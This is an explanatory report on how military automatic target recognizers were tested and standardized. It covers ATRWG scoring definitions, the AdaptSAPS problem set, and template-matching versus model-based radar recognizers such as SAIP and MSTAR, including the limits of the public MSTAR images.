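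Controlled tests could miss the effects of conditions that occur together. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, criticized the usual practice of starting from a standard condition and changing one factor at a time. Suppose detection is 90% in the standard condition, 80% with a camouflage net, and 80% when the vehicle is parked behind an earth bank. Adding the losses predicts 70% for a camouflaged vehicle behind a bank. But if the bank hides the wheels and the net hides everything else, the real figure could be far lower, and testing each condition separately wouldn't show this.

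Testing combinations of factors doesn't have to take more trials. Three factors that are each either present or absent have eight possible combinations. Changing one factor at a time covers four of them: the standard condition and one for each factor. Testers can instead choose four in which each factor is present twice and absent twice, so that some trials combine factors. However, four trials can't fully separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of the other two. Higdon compared such designs using simulated scores, so his results show that the statistics work but not how real recognizers behave.

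Dougherty's study recommended that an independent organization test and certify each recognizer before the Air Force bought it, much as a central facility already did for inertial navigation systems. Developers could still use easy ranges to find faults, but the decision to buy wouldn't depend on their demonstrations.

### Did a neural network learn the weather?

The best-known story about a misleading test of a target recognizer probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on photographs of woods with and without tanks. The researchers hold back half of the photographs for testing, and the network sorts these perfectly but fails completely on a new set. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

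*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story and looks for a source. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it in print in 1992 and called it a "legend", but Hubert repeated it in a book that year without using that word. In their version the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of the version above. In others, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or the photographs differ because of how someone developed the film. By 1994 a contributor to an online forum on computer risks was asking whether it had really happened. No version includes the researchers' names or cites a report.

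A real project resembles the story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered recognizer, similar to a simple neural network, to find tanks in aerial photographs for the Army. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The weather explanation fits this project badly, because the team first filtered out each photograph's overall brightness, the clue that the network in the story supposedly used.

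The doubt about brightness may have come from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, where the speaker described a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin said he had suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't claim that anyone had checked.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people later retold Fredkin's suggestion as fact. This is plausible, but the link between the talk and the project is a guess. The Army classified the project's final reports, so an unpublicized failure is also possible. The story is best treated as undocumented.

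The fault it describes is still possible, because holding back half of the photographs gives no protection if both halves come from the same two days. But in measured cases, the drop in performance tends to be smaller than in the story. The article cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, in which a program trained to recognize cars in one collection of photographs scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. The program had learned some features of the collection as well as some features of cars.

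## What did the Automatic Target Recognizer Working Group standardize?

In the 1980s, government testers and defense contractors formed the Automatic Target Recognizer Working Group to agree on how to store test images and score recognizers. Shared definitions let sponsors compare results from different developers. In 2000 the Pentagon asked the group to design standard problem sets, which combine test images with rules for using them. These standards could not make the test images resemble combat conditions.

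### Agreeing on what to count

In 1986, after about 25 years of research on recognizers, Bhanu wrote that work on evaluating them was still in its infancy and that the field had no standard definitions of its main scores. In *Perspective on automatic target recognition evaluation technology*, Sadjadi and Bazakos (1991) wrote that each generation of recognizers had its own stage of evaluation technology.

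The choice of definition could change a score by several points. Bhanu described the usual practice as dividing the number of correctly classified targets by the number of all targets in the test. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* divides by the number of objects the recognizer classified, which leaves out the targets it missed. The 85% naming score in Dougherty's radar figures would be 77% by the older definition.

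Bhanu also gave the number of false alarms per image, which depends on the camera's field of view. Suppose one camera has a view 2 degrees wide and 1.5 degrees high, and another has a view three times as wide and three times as high. A recognizer that raises one false alarm per image with both cameras raises 0.33 false alarms per square degree with the narrow camera and 0.04 with the wide one.

The working group's chartered goals were to standardize image data formats and establish uniform criteria for evaluating recognizers. ATRWG, now called the Automatic Target Recognition Working Group, also lets researchers, developers and testers exchange technical information. Members must be US citizens, work on a government contract and hold a security clearance. These rules make it easier to discuss classified sensors and targets, but they keep out many university researchers. Ratches wrote in 2011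 that limits on distributing classified data had made it difficult to get new ideas from academics.

The group's public page doesn't describe its data format or its definitions, and only account holders can use its restricted site. Public radar files from MSTAR, a 1990s program of DARPA and the Air Force, show what a common format has to hold. According to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, each file starts with a header that records the details of the vehicle, the radar and the image. The header is followed by the strength of the radar echo at each pixel and then its phase, meaning the position of the returning wave in its cycle. Without the header, a developer wouldn't know the angle from which the radar saw the vehicle and couldn't choose the right templates.

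*Definitions and Performance Measures* is probably a fair guide to the scoring questions the group had to settle, because its author, Bruce Schachter, also worked on the group's later guidelines. Evaluators have to decide, for example, whether a tank's shadow, the dust behind it or a bush in front of it counts as part of the tank. They also need a rule for partial detections. A recognizer might outline only a tank's hot engine, which covers 40 of the tank's 100 pixels. That is a miss if the outline has to cover half the tank, but a hit if only the outline's center has to fall on the tank.

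Evaluators also disagree about how to score vehicles that aren't on the target list. Suppose a recognizer searches 10 square kilometers and reports 10 bushes and 10 unlisted army trucks as targets. Its false alarm rate is 2 per square kilometer if the trucks count as mistakes, and 1 if evaluators ignore them. Schachter suggests that evaluators put such objects in a "don't care" class that has no effect on the score, as long as they do so for everyone.

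### From definitions to problem sets

Shared definitions are of limited use if each company tests its recognizer on its own images. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had a program of about $7.5 million a year to address this problem. According to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001), officials wanted to establish standard tests and provide an "honest broker" assessment of the leading recognizers, in line with a 1997 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. They also planned to use the working group to spread best practices.

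The form lists the delivery of the first problem sets, for radar images, among the accomplishments of fiscal year 2000, which ended in September 2000, but describes it in the future tense. That November, the Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Science and Technology commissioned the working group to write guidelines for problem sets that the government would sanction. The Pentagon may therefore have been paying for problem sets before it had agreed on how to make them.

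Merle, Reynolds and colleagues (2002), in *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments*, set out what a problem set should contain:

- training and test images, with both targets and clutter
- truth information, so that evaluators can check the recognizer's answers
- experiments that every developer has to run
- a standard method for analyzing the results
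- documentation of the operating conditions that the images cover

The required experiments matter because two developers with the same images could still divide them differently into training and test sets. One might train on tanks seen from the north and south and test on tanks seen from the northeast. Another might mix all the angles before dividing the images, which would make the test much easier.

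Part of each problem set is meant to be distributed widely so that developers can build and test their recognizers. The government keeps another part sequestered for its own assessments. Merle and colleagues expected problem sets to help agencies decide which recognizers to fund or move into service, to help developers find the conditions that still caused trouble, and to measure the state of the art for the whole field.

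The sequestered images become a little less useful as a test each time the government reports a score on them, because developers learn a little about which changes help, even if they never see the images. A problem set that many companies use for years therefore needs new sequestered images, which means paying for more flights and vehicles.

### The Air Force's version

The Air Force Research Laboratory had its own evaluation center, COMPASE (Comprehensive Assessment of Sensor Exploitation). Its terms cover a case that a simple detection score misses, in which an operator wants one particular type of vehicle, called the assigned target. The cue correct rate is the share of the recognizer's reports of that type that are correct, and the confuser rejection rate is the share of confusers that it rejects.

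Suppose the assigned target is the T-72, a Soviet tank, and the test includes 100 T-72s and 100 confusers. The recognizer labels 90 of the T-72s and 30 of the confusers as T-72s. Its cue correct rate is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%, and its confuser rejection rate is 70%. On a battlefield with 10 T-72s and 1,000 confusers, the same recognizer would label about 9 T-72s and 300 confusers as T-72s, so its cue correct rate would fall to about 3%.

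In August 2003 COMPASE and the laboratory's data management group released AdaptSAPS, a problem set for recognizers that keep learning after deployment. Steve Welby of DARPA had prompted the work that April when he said at a conference that fixed test problems had become less relevant to the military. Wise and colleagues list the working group's guidelines among their influences.

A recognizer under test first trains on 72 images of a single T-72, all from the same downward angle, and 72 images of easy background. It then faces ten simulated missions of 120 images each. For every image, it decides whether a target is present and estimates the probability. The software then reveals the right answer, as if an analyst had checked the image, and the recognizer can adjust itself before the next one. The missions get harder in several ways:

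| Mission | Targets | Background | Confusers | Targets / confusers / background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | T-72s much like the training tank | Grass fields, forest canopy | None | 40% / 0% / 60% |
| Baseline | T-72 variants | Edges of roads and woods, large buildings | A test object made of simple metal shapes | 40% / 10% / 50% |
| Confusers | T-72 variants | Same as baseline | Test object, truck, bulldozer | 40% / 30% / 30% |
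| Hard | Several types of combat vehicle | Small buildings and other isolated man-made objects | Test object, truck, bulldozer | 40% / 30% / 30% |

The software combines two measurements into one score, where lower is better:

Score = (E + (1 − D)) ÷ 2

D is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that the recognizer rates a randomly chosen target above a randomly chosen non-target. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. E measures the error in the recognizer's stated probabilities. The software divides the images into five equal bins and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the actual share of targets. If the average stated probability in a bin is 70% but only half the images contain targets, the gap is 0.2. E is the root mean square of the five gaps.

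Combining D and E into one score can hide a useless recognizer. Suppose a program gives every image a 40% probability of containing a target because 40% of the images do. It can't distinguish targets from non-targets, so D is 0.5. But roughly 40% of the images in each bin of 24 will contain targets, so E is only about 0.09 and the score is about 0.3. A recognizer that ranks a target above a non-target 80% of the time but gives badly wrong probabilities (an E of 0.4) also scores 0.3. Wise and colleagues acknowledged that their measure was imperfect and asked for better ones.

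AdaptSAPS also lacked the sequestered portion that the guidelines recommended. All its images came from the public MSTAR files, so a developer could study the whole test in advance. The software removed the answers from the image headers, and the instructions asked developers not to use the recorded place and time. But all the background images came from Alabama, while many of the target images came from Florida, so a program could in principle learn to recognize the site from the ground around the vehicle, without using the header.

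By January 2004, 41 people had downloaded the package from the Air Force's site, and a public code-sharing site had recorded 295 downloads. Many questionnaire respondents said they were still experimenting and had no real conclusions. Wise and colleagues knew of two forthcoming papers that used the package.

### Why two ROC curves can be hard to compare

Problem sets let developers draw their ROC curves from the same images. Risko, Thompson and colleagues (2011), in *Redefining automatic target recognition (ATR) performance standards*, argued that the curves were still inadequate for comparing algorithms. A ROC curve doesn't show how different the targets and clutter already were in the input data, how well the algorithm separated them, how complex the algorithm is, or how well it will generalize to new data.

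Testing recognizers on the same images removes much of the uncertainty about the input data, but not about how well they generalize. A recognizer that stores thousands of templates and one that uses a few general features could produce identical curves on a problem set but might perform very differently on a vehicle that isn't in it.

Reducing a curve to the area under it, as AdaptSAPS does, loses more information. Suppose recognizer A finds 60% of targets with no false alarms, and its curve then rises in a straight line until it reports everything. Recognizer B's curve rises in a straight line from zero until it finds every target while wrongly reporting 40% of the clutter. Both have an area of 0.8, but they suit different jobs:

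| Clutter wrongly reported | Targets found by A | Targets found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

A would be better for a missile and B for an analyst who can check many reports. Bassham, Bauer and Miller (2006), in *Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation Using Decision Analysis Techniques*, warned that the Air Force's evaluation methods didn't necessarily deliver the better system to the people who would use it. They proposed a method that considers both the evaluator's and the user's points of view.

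The curve is also slightly artificial. Evaluators draw it by moving one threshold, but Schachter points out that an engineer who needed a very low false alarm rate would change the algorithm as well. The curve may therefore understate the performance the same team could achieve at low false alarm rates.

### Standard tests and real conditions

Schachter distinguishes a test's internal validity from its external validity. A test is internally valid if it is fair and nothing extraneous explains the result, and externally valid if the result carries over to real operations. Shared images, fixed experiments and sequestered data mainly improve internal validity.

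Problem sets help with external validity in one respect, because a buyer can learn from the documentation which conditions the images cover. AdaptSAPS, for example, left out every image taken from a downward angle steeper than 17 degrees, which also removed the tanks with turned turrets. A buyer who read the description would know that even a perfect score gave no evidence about those cases. Clutter is harder to document because there is no accepted measure of it.

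Even a well-documented test can become outdated. Dougherty's panel observed in 2005 that important targets, once large military vehicles in forests and fields, now included pickup trucks and individual people in cities. Developers who spend years improving their scores on tanks in fields may make little progress on recognizing a truck in a crowded street.

Evaluators could try to predict performance in conditions they hadn't tested. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) assessed the state of such methods for radar recognizers at Lincoln Laboratory. In *Research Area 3*, an undated list of topics that includes target recognition for weapons, the Doolittle Institute still sought methods to assess, evaluate or predict recognizer performance.

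### The proposal to certify recognizers

Dougherty's panel modeled its proposed independent certifier on the Central Inertial Guidance Test Facility at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. One of the panel's government advisers, Lori Westerkamp, had helped write the problem set guidelines, so the panel presumably knew about them and still thought a certifier was necessary. The panel thought developers were naturally too enthusiastic about their own systems.

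A recognizer is harder to certify than a navigation system. Testers can compare a navigation system's reported position with its true position, and the result doesn't depend on which enemy vehicles are nearby. A recognizer's certificate would apply only to certain vehicles, backgrounds and sensors, and small changes could invalidate it. Dougherty describes a program that updated its sensor between development and production. The recognizer then performed worse with its stored signatures, which the program had collected at great expense with the older sensor.

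It's unclear whether the Air Force ever set up the certifying body. COMPASE already evaluated recognizers, but it was part of the laboratory that sponsored much of the research, so it wasn't fully independent. In his later textbook chapter, Schachter leaves it to the buyer to arrange independent testing and check the seller's claims. This suggests buyers couldn't rely on a central certifier, though the Air Force may still have adopted a limited version of the proposal.

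ATRWG still existed in June 2024, when its public page invited eligible people to join a mailing list for upcoming meetings. Its charter goals are still common formats and uniform evaluation. According to a later edition of *Definitions and Performance Measures*, its workshops also cover topics such as image quality, target tracking, the alignment of images with map coordinates and the progress of military programs.

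## How did template matching and model-based vision recognize vehicles in radar images?

In the 1990s DARPA paid for two approaches to telling vehicles apart in radar images. Lincoln Laboratory built a classifier that compared each image with stored pictures made from real radar measurements. The MSTAR program built a recognizer that predicted a vehicle's appearance from a geometric model and checked the prediction against the image. Lincoln's classifier classified 94% of images correctly in a test on vehicles much like those it had stored. MSTAR's developers hoped their recognizer would handle conditions that nobody had measured. The two groups don't seem to have published a direct comparison. By 2021 another laboratory was using geometric models to produce the stored pictures for template matching.

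### Why one tank gives many radar images

Unlike a photograph, which changes gradually as the camera moves around a vehicle, a radar image can change abruptly, because most of the echo comes from a few places on the vehicle. A flat steel plate acts like a mirror and sends the pulse back only when it faces the radar almost squarely. Three surfaces that meet at right angles form a corner, which returns the pulse over a much wider range of directions. In an image of an M35 army truck that Novak and colleagues published in 1997, one bright spot came from the corner between the floor and two walls of the cargo bed. The spot disappears if the truck turns until a wall hides that corner.

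Reflectors that stay in view can also brighten and fade. Each pixel shows the combined echoes from a small patch, and because echoes are waves, they can reinforce or cancel each other. The radar that collected the MSTAR images worked at 9.6 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3.1 centimeters. Suppose two equally strong reflectors on a tank are 30 centimeters apart, side by side as seen from the radar, and their echoes reinforce each other. If the tank turns by 1.5 degrees, one reflector ends up about 8 millimeters farther from the radar than the other. The pulse covers that extra distance twice, so the echoes are now half a wavelength out of step and cancel, and the pixel goes dark. Engineers call this fluctuation target speckle.

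When the radar flattens a vehicle into an image, it sorts echoes by distance. The top of a turret is closer to the aircraft than the ground beneath it, so the turret appears shifted toward the aircraft. This effect, called layover, increases with the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. A point two meters above the ground shifts by about half a meter at 15 degrees and about 1.2 meters at 30 degrees.

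Even the aircraft's direction of flight changes how a vehicle looks in a radar image. Verbout, Irving and Hanes simulated three images of an M48 tank for *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (1993). The radar viewed the same side of the tank from the same height each time, and only the radar's direction of travel relative to its line of sight changed. The three images looked very different because the same reflectors appeared in different places.

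The vehicle's shape can also change. When the crew turns the turret, the gun barrel moves, and some corners between turret and hull disappear while others form. An open hatch adds a new plate, and a fuel drum on the back adds a curved reflector. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, listed such changes among the conditions the program had to handle, along with partial concealment and differences between vehicles of the same type. They wrote that these conditions could have a "profound impact" on the signature.

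### Lincoln Laboratory's template classifier

Lincoln built its classifier for Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), a DARPA system meant to help image intelligence (IMINT) analysts keep up with imagery from reconnaissance drones. The classifier received a small image chip of each suspicious object that the detection stages passed on. It had to name the vehicle in the chip or report that the object was none of the vehicles it could recognize.

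To build the templates, engineers imaged each vehicle from all sides with an airborne radar, divided the full circle into 72 steps of five degrees, and averaged the images within each step into one template. For an earlier version of the classifier, which Novak's team described in the Lincoln Laboratory Journal in 1993, each template was the average of five images taken one degree apart. Averaging suppresses speckle because a pixel that is bright in only one of the five images becomes fairly dim in the template, while one that is bright in all five stays bright.

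Two images of the same tank can differ in overall brightness, for instance because of how the radar was calibrated. According to Verbout and colleagues, the 1993 classifier corrected for this by normalizing the chip and the template, scaling each so that the squares of its pixel values added up to one. After that, only the pattern of bright and dark pixels affected the comparison.

**Measuring the error.** The SAIP classifier scored each template by the mean squared error (MSE), the same measure that the infrared template matchers used:

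MSE = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the chip, tᵢ is the value of the same pixel in the template, and N is the number of pixels. For example, a chip with four pixels might have the normalized values 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A tank template with the values 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 differs by 0.1 at every pixel, so the error is 0.01. A truck template with the values 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 has its bright pixel in the wrong place, and its error is 0.19.

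The 1993 classifier instead used a correlation score, calculated by multiplying matching pixels and adding the products. For images scaled this way, the sum of the squared differences equals 2 − 2 × the correlation, so the two measures rank the templates in the same order. In the example, the tank template has a correlation of 0.98 and the truck template 0.62.

The earlier stages located the vehicle only roughly, so the classifier aligned the chip with each template by shifting it up to 12 pixels in each direction and keeping the smallest error. It tested 625 positions (25 × 25) per template.

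Like the infrared recognizers, the classifier chose the type with the lowest error, but it reported "unknown" if even that error was too large. The 1993 version rejected any chip whose best correlation was below 0.7, so the truck template above would not have counted as a match.

To test the SAIP classifier, Novak and colleagues used images of 18 vehicles that the MSTAR program had collected at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama in the fall of 1995. They built templates from ten vehicles and tested the classifier on the other eight. Six of these were of types already represented in the templates, with two more examples each of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 and M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicles. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were confusers, which the classifier was supposed to label "unknown". The team repeated the test at several resolutions, with and without a technique that sharpened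 each image by reprocessing the strength and phase of the echoes.

| Resolution of the radar image | Correct without sharpening | Correct with sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 meters | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 meters | 84.1% | not reported |
| 1.0 meter | 45.4% | 73.4% |

At 0.3-meter resolution, a tank seven meters long and 3.5 meters wide covers about 270 resolution cells. At 1.0 meter it covers about 25, leaving little pattern to compare. The bottom row mattered most for SAIP because the planned Global Hawk drone was to survey about 140,000 square kilometers a day at 1.0 meter and use the finer resolution only for a second look.

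The 94% result covers a narrow range of conditions. All the vehicles stood at the same site, and the radar's downward angle was 17 degrees for the templates and 15 degrees for the tests. At the finest resolution, the classifier rejected 39 of 255 images of a T-72 carrying fuel drums and misidentified the Humvee as an M113 personnel carrier in 37 of 244 images. A looser rejection threshold would have recovered some of the T-72s but would also have accepted more Humvees as targets.

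### The cost of storing every view

Ten vehicles with 72 templates each need only 720 templates. But the requirement for SAIP soon grew to 20 types of vehicle, as Novak, Owirka and Brower (1998) reported in *Performance of a 20-target MSE classifier*. Layover changes with the depression angle, so a designer who wanted to cover a range of flight altitudes might store templates for five depression angles:

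20 types × 72 directions × 5 depression angles = 7,200 templates

If each vehicle also came in ten configurations, with different turret positions, hatches and external equipment, the library would need 72,000 templates. Ten is a low number, since turning the turret in five-degree steps alone gives 72 positions. Verbout and colleagues estimated that covering different flight directions would increase storage roughly tenfold again.

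An aircraft can collect images for these templates from all sides of a vehicle by flying four straight legs around it, so five depression angles take 20 legs. A single pass can cover a whole field of parked vehicles, as at Redstone, but ten configurations would still take 200 legs, with crews turning turrets and fitting equipment between configurations.

Searching the library takes computing time as well. With ten vehicle types, the classifier had to make 10 × 72 × 625 = 450,000 comparisons for each chip. With 20 types in ten configurations each, it would need 9 million, even if it used the aircraft's known depression angle to skip four-fifths of the library.

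Novak and colleagues reduced the work by running a quick comparison on the unsharpened image first. Its top choice was right only 47.8% of the time, but the correct type was among its top five 95.4% of the time. The slower comparison of sharpened images then considered only those five types and 18 of the 72 directions, nine near the estimated direction and nine near the opposite one, because the vehicles look much the same to radar from front and back. It also tried fewer positions, leaving 7,290 comparisons in all. The two-stage version was about 30 times faster, and its accuracy at 1.0 meter fell from 73.4% to 70.0%.

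Identification still required more computation than any other part of the system. In *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) estimated that sharpening and classifying the chips would take 1,408 million arithmetic operations a second, about three-quarters of the total for the Lincoln components they listed. This work needed 20 of the 38 processors, while the detector, which examined every pixel the radar sent, needed only four.

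Verbout and colleagues found a way to avoid the tenfold increase for the direction of flight. They replaced each flat template with a three-dimensional one that recorded the positions and strengths of the reflectors. From this, the software could calculate the flat image that a radar flying in any given direction would produce, then compare it with the chip as before. They made the three-dimensional templates from existing radar images and considered their experimental results promising. Their classifier still relied on measurements of the vehicle, but it used a mathematical model of the radar to calculate views from directions that had not been flown.

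### MSTAR's loop of prediction and comparison

MSTAR's developers went further and also predicted the vehicle's echoes. Engineers prepared the target models in advance, and the software used them to form and test hypotheses while it examined an image (Diemunsch and Wissinger, 1998, *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*). The central part of the recognizer was called PEMS after its four tasks: predict, extract, match and search.

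Suppose the radar has found a T-72 that faces 40 degrees away from the line of sight, with its turret turned to one side. A recognizer of this kind would go through the following steps:

1. **Hypothesize.** A quick first look at the chip produces a short list of possibilities, such as a T-72 at 40 degrees, an M1 tank at 45 degrees, or a BMP-2 facing the other way.
2. **Predict.** The software turns its geometric model of a T-72 to 40 degrees and calculates which surfaces and corners should return strong echoes. It then works out where they should appear in the image, given the radar's position and flight path.
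3. **Extract.** It reduces the real chip to features that it can compare with the prediction, such as bright points and short lines.
4. **Match.** It scores how well the predicted features line up with the extracted ones. Perhaps 14 of 20 predicted points have a counterpart in the image, and the six that don't are all on the turret.
5. **Search.** The software then tries a related hypothesis, such as the same tank with its turret turned by 30 degrees, and returns to the prediction step. If 19 points now line up, it keeps the new hypothesis. It stops when no change improves the score, and it reports "unknown" if the best score is still too low.

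The main difference from a template classifier is that model-based software analyzes individual parts of a vehicle. In the 1993 Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Dudgeon and Lacoss argued that this could in principle make recognition more robust when part of a target was hidden or the target varied. If a wall hides the front half of a tank, the rear half can still match its prediction point by point. A template classifier that uses mean squared error adds up the differences over the whole chip, so the hidden half counts against the correct template.

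The loop also avoids trying every combination. A tank with 72 possible directions, 72 turret positions and an open or closed hatch has 10,368 possible states, but a search that settled these properties one at a time would test only 72 + 72 + 2 = 146. However, the turret can't be matched reliably until the software has the hull's direction roughly right, so a wrong choice early on can send the search toward the wrong vehicle. Wissinger, Washburn and colleagues (1996), in *Search algorithms for model-based SAR ATR*, described a module that directed the search and was designed to minimize computation.

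### The case for each approach

The main argument for models, made by Keydel and colleagues, was that a recognizer that relies on measured images can handle only the situations in its library, whereas one that uses models can adjust its predictions to a new situation without retraining. If an enemy started parking tanks with their turrets reversed, the developer of a template classifier would need new images of every tank in that position, while MSTAR's software would only have to turn the turret on its model. Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues (1999) wrote in *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit* that the program's goal was to recognize vehicles in any pose and configuration, despite large differences within a type.

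Verbout and colleagues, who were trying to improve on template matching, acknowledged that it is easy to program and has an intuitive structure. Templates also record whatever the radar detected, including weld seams, tow cables and other details that a designer might leave out of a geometric model. SAIP's analysts could check the software's results because the system showed them the best-matching templates next to the image of the suspected vehicle.

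The distinction between template matching and model-based vision is less sharp than the dispute over them suggests. Dudgeon and Lacoss pointed out that every recognizer is in some sense based on a model, because it relies on assumptions about what targets and clutter look like. Template matching, for example, relies on the assumption that a vehicle will look much as it did on the flight that recorded the template images.

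Template classifiers become less accurate as the vehicle in the field differs more from the stored one, and model-based recognizers become less accurate as simulated echoes differ more from real ones. Templates should therefore do better when the vehicle is in a state that someone has measured. A model should do better when the turret has moved or the crew has added equipment, but only if the simulation is accurate enough.

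Evaluators could have measured this directly. SAIP's 94% came from images collected by the MSTAR program, so they could have run MSTAR's recognizer on the same eight vehicles, and then run both recognizers on vehicles with turned turrets and open hatches. No such test, with scores for both, appears to have been published. Part of the reason was that organizations typically tested their own algorithms on a single data set from one radar, as Novak, Halversen and colleagues (1995) had already described in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution*. They were writing about the choice of radar settings, but the practice made it just as hard to compare recognizers.

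### What the models cost

A useful model has to be very accurate. In the earlier example, a difference of 8 millimeters in the distance to two reflectors turned a bright pixel dark, so a geometric model that misplaces a bracket or hatch rim by that much can predict the wrong brightness. Comparing features reduces the problem, because a predicted corner can still fall in the right pixel when its brightness is wrong. But a real vehicle also has dents, mud and rolled-up tarpaulins, and no designer can know in advance where a crew will tie its equipment.

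Dudgeon and Lacoss wrote in 1993 that for some systems, analysts built models by studying sensor data and encoding a target's characteristics by hand, which took so long that the field needed a way to build models automatically. Like a template, a geometric model of a foreign tank requires drawings or access to the tank itself, but one model can then supply every view.

MSTAR's recognizer also needed more computing during a mission, because it had to calculate a new prediction for each hypothesis, while a template classifier reads its stored picture from memory. If a prediction took a tenth of a second and the search tested 146 hypotheses for each vehicle, each chip would take about 15 seconds. SAIP's designers expected up to 54 chips a second to reach the identification stage in a busy area, so keeping up would require about 800 processors. The actual computing load depended on how detailed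 the predictions were and how quickly the search ruled out bad hypotheses, which is why the search module was so important to the design.

### Templates made from models

Developers could avoid the delay by making the predictions before the mission and storing them as templates. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that also develops radars, did this. *Next-Gen SAR ATR* (Bray and Erteza, 2021) describes a Sandia recognizer that needs no real radar images for training. Engineers start with a computer-aided design model of a vehicle, simulate its radar echoes with a program called Xpatch, and turn the results into templates.

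Sandia's software sorts the pixels of a chip by brightness into a few classes, from darkest to brightest, and compares these classes with a stored template instead of computing a mean squared error. For each pixel of a target, the template records how often each class should occur. A dark pixel therefore counts heavily against a vehicle that is nearly always bright at that point, and lightly against one whose brightness there varies from view to view. Because only the order of the pixels by brightness matters, the result doesn't change if a radar makes every echo look twice as strong.

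By 2021 an Army demonstration version of the software ran on the radar's own electronics in nearly real time and covered 34 military vehicles. Bray and Erteza report no identification scores for it. Sandia's design can cover unmeasured conditions, as model-based systems can, without calculating predictions in flight. It still needs a large library. With the same steps as in the earlier count, 34 vehicles would need 12,240 templates before allowing for changes in configuration, although a computer can produce them without radar flights or real vehicles.

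Simulation accuracy remained a concern long after MSTAR. Bray and Erteza report that Sandia significantly improved its simulated signatures between 2017 and 2020, about two decades after MSTAR's developers tried to predict signatures while the recognizer was running. This makes it more likely that imperfect simulation seriously limited the model-based approach in the 1990s, though it doesn't prove that it held MSTAR back.

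MSTAR's images became more widely used than its recognizer. For example, O'Sullivan, DeVore and colleagues (2001) used the public images in *SAR ATR performance using a conditionally Gaussian model* to test a method between template matching and model-based vision. It modeled each radar value with a bell curve that depended on the vehicle's type and orientation, and it estimated both together. They designed it to tolerate target speckle, so it could allow for a bright point that came and went as the vehicle turned, whereas a mean squared error would have counted the full difference.

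## What happened when radar recognizers left their training conditions?

Radar recognizers became less accurate when a vehicle's version, equipment or viewing angle differed from the training images. Some changes reduced accuracy far more than others, largely because they moved more of the radar echo to new places in the image. MSTAR's evaluators tested the effects of such changes for several years. Researchers outside the program used the part of the data that the government released and commonly trained and tested on nearly identical images of the same vehicles.

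### The images that MSTAR released

The public images of vehicles come from two collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Both used STARLOS, an airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories. Its bandwidth, the range of frequencies in its signal, was about 600 megahertz (Masarik, 2022). The smallest distance a radar can resolve along its line of sight is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, here about 0.25 meters. The released images are slightly coarser, at about 0.3 meters, or one foot.

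Wise and colleagues count 17,096 image chips of targets in the release. Each chip shows one object from one direction, and the directions run all the way around it. The chips are spread very unevenly:

| Object | Individual examples | Chips | Depression angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 11 | 6,694 | 15° and 17°; one tank also at 30° and 45° |
| BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 1,285 | 15°, 17° |
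| BRDM-2 scout car | 1 | 1,415 | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 1,401 | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° |
| 2S1 self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 1,164 | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° |
| BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers | 1 of each | 880 | 15°, 17° |
| T-62 tank | 1 | 572 | 15°, 17° |
| D7 bulldozer and ZIL-131 truck | 1 of each | 1,146 | 15°, 17° |
| Slicy, a test object made of simple metal shapes | 1 | 2,539 | Nine angles from 15° to 45° |

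The images include only one vehicle for eight of the ten types. A recognizer that scores well on the 2S1 has therefore recognized one particular howitzer, and these images can't show whether it would recognize another 2S1.

The release also contains no American combat vehicles. MSTAR had imaged the M2 Bradley, the Humvee and the M35 truck, and Lincoln Laboratory used them in its own tests, but the public set includes none of them. Researchers with only the public images couldn't measure how often a recognizer would mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, which is probably the error a commander would worry about most.

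Many researchers still used the MSTAR images. Ross and four colleagues published a set of standard experiments for them in 1998, and AFRL's *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004) lists about 150 publications that had used the images by October 2003.

### Training at 17 degrees and testing at 15

In the usual experiment, a developer trains a recognizer on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tests it on 3,203 images of the ten vehicle types taken at 15 degrees. In *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, Banas, Hill and colleagues found that the two sets were so similar that the test overstated performance, and they trained on simulated images instead.

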